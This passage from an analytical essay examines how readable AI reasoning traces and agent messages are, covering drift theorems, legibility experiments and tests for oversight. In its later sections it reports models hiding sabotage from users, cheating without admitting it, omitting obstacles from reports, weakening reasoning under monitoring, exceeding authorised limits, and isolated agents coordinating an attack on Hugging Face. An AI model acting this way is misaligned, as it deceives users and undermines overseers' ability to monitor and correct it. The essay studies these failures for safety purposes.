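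A translator can also give the right answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two earlier methods for describing activations against a model that saw only the original text. With Llama, the better method and the text-only model both averaged 64% on a standard set of factual questions.

The researchers then taught a model made-up facts about imaginary people, which the translator couldn't know. Both methods scored zero. When they taught the facts to the translator instead, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, even though the model it was supposed to describe had never learned them.

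Such descriptions can still be informative. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles more broadly and could recover biographical facts that another model had learned. Bazzani and Mossing found that a Qwen model was usually better at working out a writer's native language, the age of a blogger or the period of a book from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text itself. But Li and colleagues' control is easy to run, and I would give little weight to a description that a model could have written from the text alone.

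Better reconstruction can't replace these tests either. Bazzani and Mossing trained several autoencoders for 500 rounds and tested them on tasks similar to a safety audit. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how a model had solved a mathematics problem.

### What the reader has to trust

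Translation leaves the agent unchanged, so developers can use it on a finished system or on one that has never seen a human sentence, and the agents communicate with each other as well as before. But a person who can't read the original has no direct way to notice a mistake in the translation. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) supports the second worry. It finds that an oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, so it may fail to mention something that the internal state contains.

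An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each vector, which limits how much people can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens.

Some concepts also have no human word. The translator of Andreas and colleagues always picks the closest phrase on its list, even if every phrase fits badly. In the shapes game, "hexagon" and "octagon" both become "many", so the reader can't see a distinction the agents make. When a person says "many", the translator has to turn it into one of the two shapes, which adds a detail the person never gave. This may be one reason the colour and bird agents understood people less well than the model of a person understood the agents.

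Developers could reduce the risk by showing q next to each translation and marking a vector as untranslatable when even the best score is poor. An activation oracle helps readers less because it answers in plain sentences with no sign of certainty, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. An autoencoder's reconstruction error roughly indicates how reliable the whole description is, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it only weakly useful for judging individual claims.

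Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated agents' codes for photographs into English using only a collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of human captions. The translations usually named the main objects but lost finer details, and their BLEU scores were only about 6 to 9 out of 100. Agents from different training runs developed different codes even when they played the same game, so developers would need a new translator for each system and would have to test it again whenever further training changed the agents' code.

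## Reasoning traces: text that the reward does not read

A reasoning model plays both roles in the reference game. It writes the trace as the speaker, then uses the trace as the listener to produce an answer. Both roles share the same weights, so reward training adapts them to each other, as it did with the speakers and listeners trained together in the picture games.

With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, the model's average reward on a question *x* with the right answer *y* is

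average reward = Σ π(trace | x) · π(y | x, trace)

The sum covers every trace the model could write. A trace affects the reward only through the second factor, the probability that this model gives the right answer after writing it. If a clear trace leads the model to the right answer 80% of the time and a muddled one 90% of the time, training favours the muddled one.

Sullivan and Koller give examples from the small models they trained on school arithmetic. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer. A reward-trained Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. In another, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy has made 20 more than Lily. A reward-trained Gemma model wrote that Lily had 100 friends, added 20 and got the correct total of 120. Either trace would earn the full reward. A Gemma model trained only to imitate worked solutions also made such an error,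 writing that 15 − 15 = 5 on the way to a correct answer.

Unreliable traces are a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning in human language lets overseers look for intent to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

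### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller define drift over the trace and the answer together. If P is the probability that people would write a particular trace and answer, and π is the model's probability, then

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL( P(trace, answer | x) ‖ π(trace, answer | x) )

Nobody can calculate P for real human language. The proofs only need it to exist and to give every possible text some probability, however small. They establish three results:

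- Imitation bounds drift. If a model imitates a fixed source of text and its loss never rises, there is a finite number γ such that LD(π) ≤ γ throughout training.
- Answer-only reward does not bound drift. Among all training runs in which the average reward never falls, sup LD(π) = ∞.
- Any cap on drift caps the reward. For every cap ε there is a looser cap δ > ε such that the best reward with LD(π) ≤ δ is higher than the best reward with LD(π) ≤ ε.

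The imitation result holds because cross-entropy grows without bound as a model's probability for a text in the training data approaches zero. If the loss never rises during a run, that probability can't approach zero. The theorem therefore guarantees a limit, but γ may be so large that the limit isn't useful. γ grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability among people and its probability in the training data, and that ratio could be enormous for traces of several hundred words.

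To prove the second result, Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model. If only 1% of its responses come from the starting model, its drift is about 4.6 (ln 100) higher than before, and the drift keeps growing as that share shrinks.

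This proof assumes that a model can give the right answer after any trace. A real network may need the trace to work out the answer, in which case an arbitrary string would lower its reward. Sullivan and Koller also say that their theorem shows only what reward training permits. A particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reward run on the same task.

The third proof mixes the best model under the cap with a perfect one. The mixture scores higher than any model under the cap, so it must exceed the cap.

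### Does a cap on drift make a model worse?

Sullivan and Koller base their pessimism about readability on the third theorem, but its implications for readable traces depend on how they define drift.

The definition treats two good solutions the same way it treats the greetings "hello" and "hi". Suppose half of all people calculate 12 × 15 as 10 × 15 + 2 × 15, and the other half as 12 × 10 + 12 × 5. A model that writes the first solution 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time has a drift of 1.61, which grows without limit as the second solution's share approaches zero. Yet every trace is correct, and anyone who knows arithmetic can follow it.

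A much worse model can have the same drift. A model that writes exactly as people do 20% of the time and produces gibberish otherwise has a drift of −ln 0.2, which is also 1.61. So capping this kind of drift doesn't prevent unreadable text.

The definition also counts any change in how often the model is right. Sullivan and Koller say that they don't know how quickly the achievable reward rises as the cap loosens, but a simple case gives an idea. If people answer a question correctly with probability *h* and the model does so with probability *a*, the smallest possible drift is

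h · ln(h/a) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − a))

A model reaches this minimum when its correct responses read exactly like people's correct responses, and its wrong ones like people's wrong ones.

| People who answer correctly | Least drift at 99% accuracy | Least drift at 99.9% accuracy | Least drift at 100% accuracy | Least model-first divergence at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.37 | ∞ | 0.11 |
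| 50% | 1.61 | 2.76 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 6.78 | ∞ | 4.61 |

The infinities in the fourth column come entirely from wrong answers that the model no longer gives. The last column measures divergence in the opposite direction, model-first, as an ordinary KL penalty does, and all its figures are finite. A cap above a perfect model's figure allows that model, so the third theorem fails for model-first divergence. Even if only one person in a million solves a problem, a model that always writes like that person has a model-first divergence of 13.8 over its whole response.

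So the theorem doesn't show that good reasoning has to become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller's worry is better founded for problems that nobody has solved, where there may be no human reasoning for the model to resemble. The model then has to find new reasoning during training, and a reward based only on the answer doesn't favor readable reasoning. They suspect that drift is a side effect of finding new reasoning in this way.

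### The experiment with small models

Sullivan and Koller tested this idea on three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Base models have learned to continue text but haven't had chat training. They trained one set of copies to imitate worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and another set with a reward for correct answers. They repeated each combination of model and training method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

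To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the fragments to three small chat models without the question. The models had to predict the original model's answer, whether or not it was right.

The legibility scores below compare reward training with imitation, so a negative score means the reward-trained model's traces were harder to read. The first column counts problems where the untrained model's first or last answer was right, because base models often invented further questions and answered those too.

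| Model | Right before training | Right after reward training | Right after imitation | Legibility to outside readers | The same at similar accuracy | Legibility to copies trained the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

About two thirds of Qwen's gain from reward training came from learning to stop after its first answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn more. This fits the idea that drift accompanies new behaviour.

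The scores are areas under a curve, and +0.56 makes sense only if the calculation roughly adds up the ten points instead of averaging them. If so, Llama's −0.24 means that readers guessed correctly about 2 or 3 percentage points less often on average, or about 5 points less often in the second half of the trace if the whole gap came from there. These traces were somewhat harder to follow but far from unreadable.

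The last column is evidence that separate runs develop their own habits, since reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading each other's traces than imitation-trained copies were. The reward-trained copies were also worse at arithmetic, so they may just have been poorer readers in general. But the gap remained when the researchers compared copies of similar accuracy, at −0.15 for Llama and −0.14 for Gemma. Qwen's reward-trained copies were better at arithmetic, and matching accuracy reduced their advantage in reading each other's traces from +0.56 to +0.39.

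The researchers also tested whether the models were using their traces by replacing them with traces of similar length from other problems. This made the models much less likely to give their original answers. But one set of imitation-trained Gemma copies, chosen to match the reward-trained copies' accuracy, depended much less on their traces, which makes the matched comparison for Gemma less convincing.

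Other differences could explain part of the result. The imitation runs copied GSM8K's concise solutions, and the chat models that served as readers may well have learned from similar text, so the familiar style could have made those traces easier for them to read. Qwen also differs from the other two models in size and earlier training, so its result can't be attributed to prior ability alone. A better test would give the same model one set of problems it can already solve and another that it can't.

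Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and one dataset, and that they didn't test the third theorem. The dataset is easy by general standards, but they chose it because it is hard for a model of this size. Still, their models never wrote anything as strange as the worst passages from much larger models.

### DeepSeek's mixture of English and Chinese

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model at a much larger scale with almost the same reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a program checked mathematical answers against a key and ran code against tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it thought human reasoning patterns might keep the model from finding better ones.

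R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Training included only a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 updates, so over 10,400 updates the penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

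For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language scores 0.9. Translating those words would add 0.1 to the total reward, while a correct answer adds 1. Meaning does not affect the score, so a nonsensical trace made up of English words scores 1.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable when the reward was added. Performance in mathematics was about the same with the reward, and performance in coding was slightly worse. Sullivan and Koller take the drop in coding performance as support for their third theorem, but this support is weak because the drop was small and affected only one of the two subjects.

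*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage of R1's training. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
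| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 after the first imitation stage | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reward training, with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| After the second imitation stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The model in the second row had not yet had any reward training for reasoning, so its drop in scores cannot be attributed to readability. Comparing R1-Zero with the final R1 is more useful. R1 was slightly better on the AIME and much better at coding, but 4 points worse on the science questions and 9 points worse on the Chinese competition. DeepSeek changed the examples, the rewards and the amount of training at the same time, so none of these differences measures the effect of readability alone. They do show that a more readable model can match or beat an unconstrained one on some difficult tests.

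Guo and colleagues warn that R1 may still reason and reply in English when someone writes to it in a language other than English or Chinese.

It isn't clear that mixing languages is drift. Bilingual people do it too, as Sullivan and Koller point out, and a bilingual reader could follow the result. It may even help a model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced the mixing to the stage of training that rewards correct answers. They found that forcing a model to write in one language lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points when they guided the model with a small program that predicted which switches would help.

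But the restriction was applied to a finished model that had learned to reason in two languages. This disrupts a model more than training it from the start to use one. DeepSeek took the second approach when it tested the language reward, and performance fell much less. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) also casts doubt on the benefit of mixing languages, since denser mixing had no significant effect on accuracy in its tests. Traces that switched language smoothly could still be wrong in meaning, and smoother switching was associated with worse performance.

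### Illegible passages in larger models

Some traces contain passages that even a bilingual reader could not follow. Sullivan and Koller summarise a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, which found apparently nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid traces from leading models. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was useful to the model, and therefore legible to it, even though people couldn't understand it.

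The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. A model does some calculation for every token, so even a meaningless passage could help by allowing more computation. Cutting a passage also leaves a trace unlike those the model writes, which might itself harm performance. To separate these explanations, a researcher could replace the passage with equally long nonsense from another problem, much as Sullivan and Koller did with whole traces. If performance fell as far as it did after removal, the content of the original passage would matter.

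Such passages seem to be uncommon in successful traces. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the legibility of traces from five large reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. A grade of 4 meant that a person could follow the whole trace in the language of the question, and 0 meant gibberish or the wrong language. Average grades ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. R1 averaged 99.2%, though it still switched to Chinese occasionally.

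A model can have a high average grade and still produce a fair number of flawed traces. If every imperfect trace lost just one of the four points, the averages would mean that about 3% of R1's traces and about 11% of Qwen3's were imperfect. But none of the five models produced a trace with a grade below 2, and the grader usually marked traces down for being repetitive or convoluted.

Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by scrambling good traces, for example by encoding them or rewriting them in an invented language, and the scores fell to between 0% and 50%. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced similar results overall but gave Qwen3 a lower score, 93.6%. The researchers excluded every trace that led to a wrong answer, because a confused model may write badly for reasons unrelated to a private code. They may therefore have missed some illegible text, and they say their score could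 overestimate how easy models are to monitor outside benchmarks.

These models had far more reward training than the small models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment, so extensive reward training doesn't necessarily make most traces unreadable. But the results don't show that the reward kept the traces readable, because developers may have taken other steps to protect readability, as DeepSeek did with R1.

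A person can also understand every sentence of a trace without following the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues therefore graded coverage separately, meaning whether the trace contains the steps needed to reach the answer. For example, if the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, the trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" is fully legible but gets only half marks for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from.

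In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a reasoning trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models, gave two small models progressively longer parts of each trace, and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The more accurate reasoning models tended to produce less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces were the second least helpful. Its traces had scored 99.7% for legibility in the study by Emmons and colleagues.

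The two results are compatible because short traces can be clear but skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Despite the correlation, a model can be both accurate and helpful. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, though its traces were long and repetitive. Because the models differed in many ways besides accuracy, Roytburg and colleagues can't say whether reward training caused the pattern.

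### Rewarding traces that others can use

If a trace drifts because it only has to be useful to the model that wrote it, developers can make the reward also depend on how useful it is to other readers. This applies the idea of a fixed listener to reasoning.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model and a weaker, frozen one write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which model wrote each word. They trained the stronger model on the joint solutions that ended in a correct answer. If it used a notation that the weaker model could not follow, the solution was more likely to fail and be left out of the training data.

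The stronger model was a version of Llama 2 that had learned to repeat each calculation inside special brackets, as GSM8K's solutions do. Its partner was an ordinary Llama 2 chat model, which didn't use the brackets. After 20 updates, the share of solutions with brackets had fallen from 99% to zero. The stronger model's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for its partner.

Working with a partner probably didn't cause this drop in accuracy. When the researchers used the same kind of reward training without a partner, accuracy fell from 40% to 34% and the brackets stayed in 99% of solutions. They suspected that training only on successes had shifted the model towards easier problems. When they also trained it to avoid unsuccessful solutions and gave less weight to the partner's words, accuracy fell much less and the brackets still disappeared.

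In the main experiment, the stronger model was also learning to imitate its partner's words, which may explain some of the change. When the researchers prompted the partner in German, French or Serbian, the stronger model stopped writing in English within 50 updates. The method teaches a model to write for its partner, so people benefit only if the partner resembles them. The bracket notation also wasn't hard for a person to read, so the experiment hasn't shown that this method can remove a code that people can't read.

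Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried a similar idea on larger models. They cut each of the speaker model's traces after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and asked three listener models to finish it. They rewarded the speaker each time a listener reached the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Separately, they then trained the speaker to give correct answers, using human-supplied answers and excluding the words of the trace from the loss. They call the combined method REMUL.

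The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning problems for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Another model graded legibility using the instructions from Emmons and colleagues. For the last column, the researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed the Qwen model's answer, they checked whether that model mentioned the hint.

| Training | Accuracy | Legibility | Mentioned the hint |
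|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2 | 65.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 91.1 | 63.6% |
| Reward for listeners' agreement | 48.1% | 94.7 | 69.9% |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2 | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1 | 68.4% |

Rewarding only correct answers made traces slightly less legible, as Sullivan and Koller would expect. REMUL scored 3 points higher on legibility than the model rewarded only for correct answers, and 1 point lower on accuracy. Most of the accuracy difference came from a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, where REMUL scored 2.6 points lower, slightly more than chance would easily explain. The other three sets each had 250 questions or fewer, too few to detect such small differences.

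A speaker could cheat by stating its answer in the first few lines, since every listener would then agree with it. REMUL's model generally needed more of its trace to reach the right answer than the original model did, which suggests that this didn't happen. Variety among the listeners helped. With one randomly chosen listener, the gains disappeared, and with three copies of the speaker as listeners, the model mentioned hints less often than under the full method.

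How developers combine the goals of accuracy and legibility seems to matter more than any fixed trade-off between them. Adding the two rewards together produced a model that was less accurate than the original and no more legible, and the reward for correct answers stopped improving during training. A developer who had tried only this method could have concluded that making a model more legible always makes it less accurate. These results don't contradict the third theorem, which concerns the best possible model, but they show that practical training can fall far enough short of that model to leave room for improving both accuracy and legibility.

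Emmons and colleagues advise against using their legibility score as a reward, because a model may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming easier to monitor. This happened when Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model directly for mentioning hints. The model then mentioned them 78% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 46%. It also depended less on its trace than the original model did. It more often answered correctly from a shortened trace, and was less affected by errors the researchers inserted.

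## Checking the language of deployed agents

Someone evaluating a deployed agent usually can't retrain it or change its rewards, but they can read what it writes and, if the developer allows it, edit the text and run the agent again. People who report "unreadable" AI often confuse four problems, each of which needs its own test.

Suppose a shop uses two agents to handle refund claims. One examines the claim and writes a note, and the other pays or refuses. A manager who opens the log might find any of these:

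- The note is "kel rf9 kel-40", and nobody can work out what it means.
- The note is "The customer was polite", but the agents have come to use "polite" for any claim under £50.
- The note is "Refuse, because the receipt is missing". The receipt is missing, but the agent refuses every claim from that postcode anyway.
- There is no note, only a refusal.

The manager would notice the first and last problems at once. The other two notes look fine, so reading more of the log wouldn't help much.

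### A test for each condition

| Condition | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can parse the text | People or weaker models paraphrase it or continue it | They do no better with the text than without it |
| Fluent text has a private meaning | A newcomer replaces the usual partner | The newcomer does worse, although it understands messages from people |
| Readable text doesn't reflect what drove the decision | Change the stated reason, then reword or remove the text | The decision stays the same |
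| There is no text | Count the decisions that have none, and measure performance with writing switched off | Many decisions have no text, and performance hardly falls |

The first test needs a baseline. If outsiders can guess the decision 60% of the time from the claim alone, and do no better when they also see the note, then the note didn't help them. Several people should write paraphrases separately and compare them, because a confident paraphrase can still be wrong.

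The newcomer test checks a working system for pragmatic drift, the gap between what an agent's partner understands by a message and what people understand. Suppose the usual partner handles 95% of 200 claims correctly and a newcomer handles 80%. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real. But the newcomer may just be less capable. If it also does 5 points worse on notes written by people, private meanings can explain only about 10 points of the gap. The manager can also reword a note, changing "The customer was polite" to "The customer behaved courteously." If the usual partner then pays the wrong amount, it had been taking "polite" to mean more than it does in ordinary English.

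To check the third condition, the manager should change the facts as well as the text. If the agent still refuses after someone adds a receipt, the note was misleading. Deleting the note is a weaker test, because the agent may have decided to refuse for the stated reason before it wrote anything. The note would then be accurate even though deleting it changes nothing.

The fourth test shows which decisions an agent can make without leaving a written record. An agent may need to write out a long calculation to get it right, but it can probably decide to refuse a refund without writing out its reasoning.

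All these tests require the original text, since a customer who tests a summary learns only how well the summarizer writes. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of their study of reasoning traces because the companies provide only summaries of those traces.

### Weaker models as readers

Roytburg and colleagues ran the most detailed version of the first test, in which two small models (Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B) tried to finish problems from partial traces. They used 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. A trace's score is the small models' average accuracy over all its partial versions, so it is high if the trace helps them throughout and not just at the end.

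A trace could also score well by stating the answer early. When the researchers ignored everything after the answer first appeared, the ranking of the 12 reasoning models stayed much the same (average correlation 0.84). Adjusting for length changed the ranking somewhat more (0.73). Results from a third, stronger reader mostly matched those from the first two, so the ranking doesn't depend on one small model.

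The researchers then had small models judge whether a complete trace was right or wrong, a task closer to oversight. Some of the wrong traces contained a reasoning model's own mistakes. In others, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. The scores below are for mathematics and run from 0 to 1. A high score requires finding most of the wrong traces without raising many false alarms.

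| Model that wrote the traces | Planted errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Kimi K2's traces were the most helpful in the first experiment, and GPT-OSS-120B's were the second least helpful. Phi-3-Mini tended to raise fewer false alarms for models with more helpful traces, with a correlation of about 0.9 for both planted errors and the models' own errors. For the models' own errors, the correlation fell to 0.48 after adjusting for length. The planted errors also made oversight look easier than it was, especially for GPT-OSS-120B, so developers should include natural mistakes in such tests.

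On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the adjustment for length when the errors were planted, and more helpful traces went with more false alarms when the errors were natural. Roytburg and colleagues think this happened because the small models didn't know enough science. A reader can check arithmetic by redoing it, but has to know a chemical fact already or look it up.

No people took part, and a dozen models is a small sample for correlations. The first experiment also does not test the third condition, because a small model could do very well with a trace that explained the solution well but had no influence on the answer.

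### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long section on monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can tell from a trace what a model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "a substantial decrease" from earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that comparison matched outputs of similar length, shorter traces can't fully explain the decrease.

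Any of the four conditions can lower monitorability, so the overall score doesn't show what has gone wrong. The more specific results mostly concern missing text and text that may not reflect the model's reasons.

The clearest evidence concerns missing written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful runs in simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to other software. This happened at the highest reasoning settings, where one would expect the most text. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) quotes another finding from the card, that Astra shortened its reasoning in one evaluation when told that somebody was monitoring it.

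OpenAI also measured how well models could alter their reasoning on request, using more than 13,000 tasks. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. This bears on the third condition, because a trace that a model can alter on request is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. But the test doesn't show that Astra alters its reasoning when nobody asks it to.

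OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra uses private meanings to hide reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It infers that the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible because a model can do such tasks without writing much. None of these results involves garbled text, so "unreadable" is a poor description of what OpenAI found.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading traces, a less monitorable model might have received fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

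Astra's training also remains in dispute. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a technique that makes the model more capable but hides part of its reasoning. Infobae writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" without giving details. Outsiders can't settle this by reading traces, because traces don't include reasoning that the model never writes down.

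OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is the third condition in text written for users, since such a report is in clear English but omits something the reader needed to know.

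### Readable text that leaves out the reason

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found similar omissions in reasoning traces. Every model it tested for cheating, which means completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, tried to cheat. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their traces and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A reader could have understood every sentence of a trace and still not known how the model had done the task. AISI concludes that detecting cheating will probably require robust monitoring methods.

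In another AISI test, models sometimes reasoned about sabotage in their traces but hid it from users. AISI gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging their task. In cases where the models actively continued the sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about it while presenting its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why, and warns that the models may have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

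The 65% figure covers only cases in which the model was already continuing the sabotage, so it can't be used to estimate how often Mythos Preview misleads ordinary users. It does show why an overseer should compare the final messages with the traces. Someone who read only the messages would have missed sabotage that they could have found in the traces.

Oversight can fail even when an agent's language is readable. When AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its authorised limits in simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model often recognised those limits in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. The reasoning was readable and reflected what the model was doing, so an overseer who read it in time could have acted on it.

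AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists three uses of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating after something goes wrong. Unclear language is a bigger problem for monitoring than for investigation, because an investigator can spend a day working out one abbreviation, but a monitor that has to stop a harmful action can't wait that long.

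### Reading 1,300 traces after the Hugging Face incident

The largest published investigation of this kind followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 raw reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files.

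Most of the reasoning was English, though often clipped. One agent, deciding whether to end its own run to gather information for the others, wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The messages were much denser. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". METR worked out from the agent's trace and task that it was asking for ideas because the software flaw it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. METR believes the "zz" was there only to put messages at the top of a reverse-alphabetical list.

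Some of the text met the first condition because the investigators couldn't understand it. METR didn't know what an agent meant by a request to "BIND_FORGE_TO_XML_EFFECT", and it left one passage of reasoning out of its report because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. Much of the other opaque material consisted of files that agents had split into fragments and encoded. METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. An encoded file looks like gibberish, but standard tools can recover it exactly.

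The agents also often gave English words private meanings. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task illegitimately and expected to be disqualified. They called the scoring program "causal" because they believed it would check how they had got the answer. A newcomer who knew only the dictionary meanings of these words would misunderstand the messages. The investigators themselves first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

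Other agents, by contrast, often seemed to understand such messages at once. METR suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, they could have understood each other without agreeing on a code, and testing the messages on a new agent built on the same model would be a poor way to find out whether people can read them.

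The investigators couldn't test the third condition. They had an analysis agent tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scoring program, 89 in task solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping their peers (an agent could give several reasons). To test whether these reasons caused the agents to join, somebody would have to tell new copies how the scoring worked and see whether they still joined. But nobody could run that experiment because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident. METR looked for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, which is modest evidence that the agents were candid in their traces.

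Missing text was a minor problem here. METR estimates that its traces covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps came mostly from lost or truncated records and don't show that the agents had stopped writing.

The amount of text was a bigger difficulty. Many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million. The investigators therefore relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents reported differences between two sets of traces that didn't exist. Others adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted harmful code with an innocent description.

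GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. A model so similar to the writer may follow shorthand that a person can't. Because it reports its interpretation in fluent English, the summary can look clear even when the original wasn't. An investigator can check for this by having people paraphrase a random sample of passages before they see the model's version.

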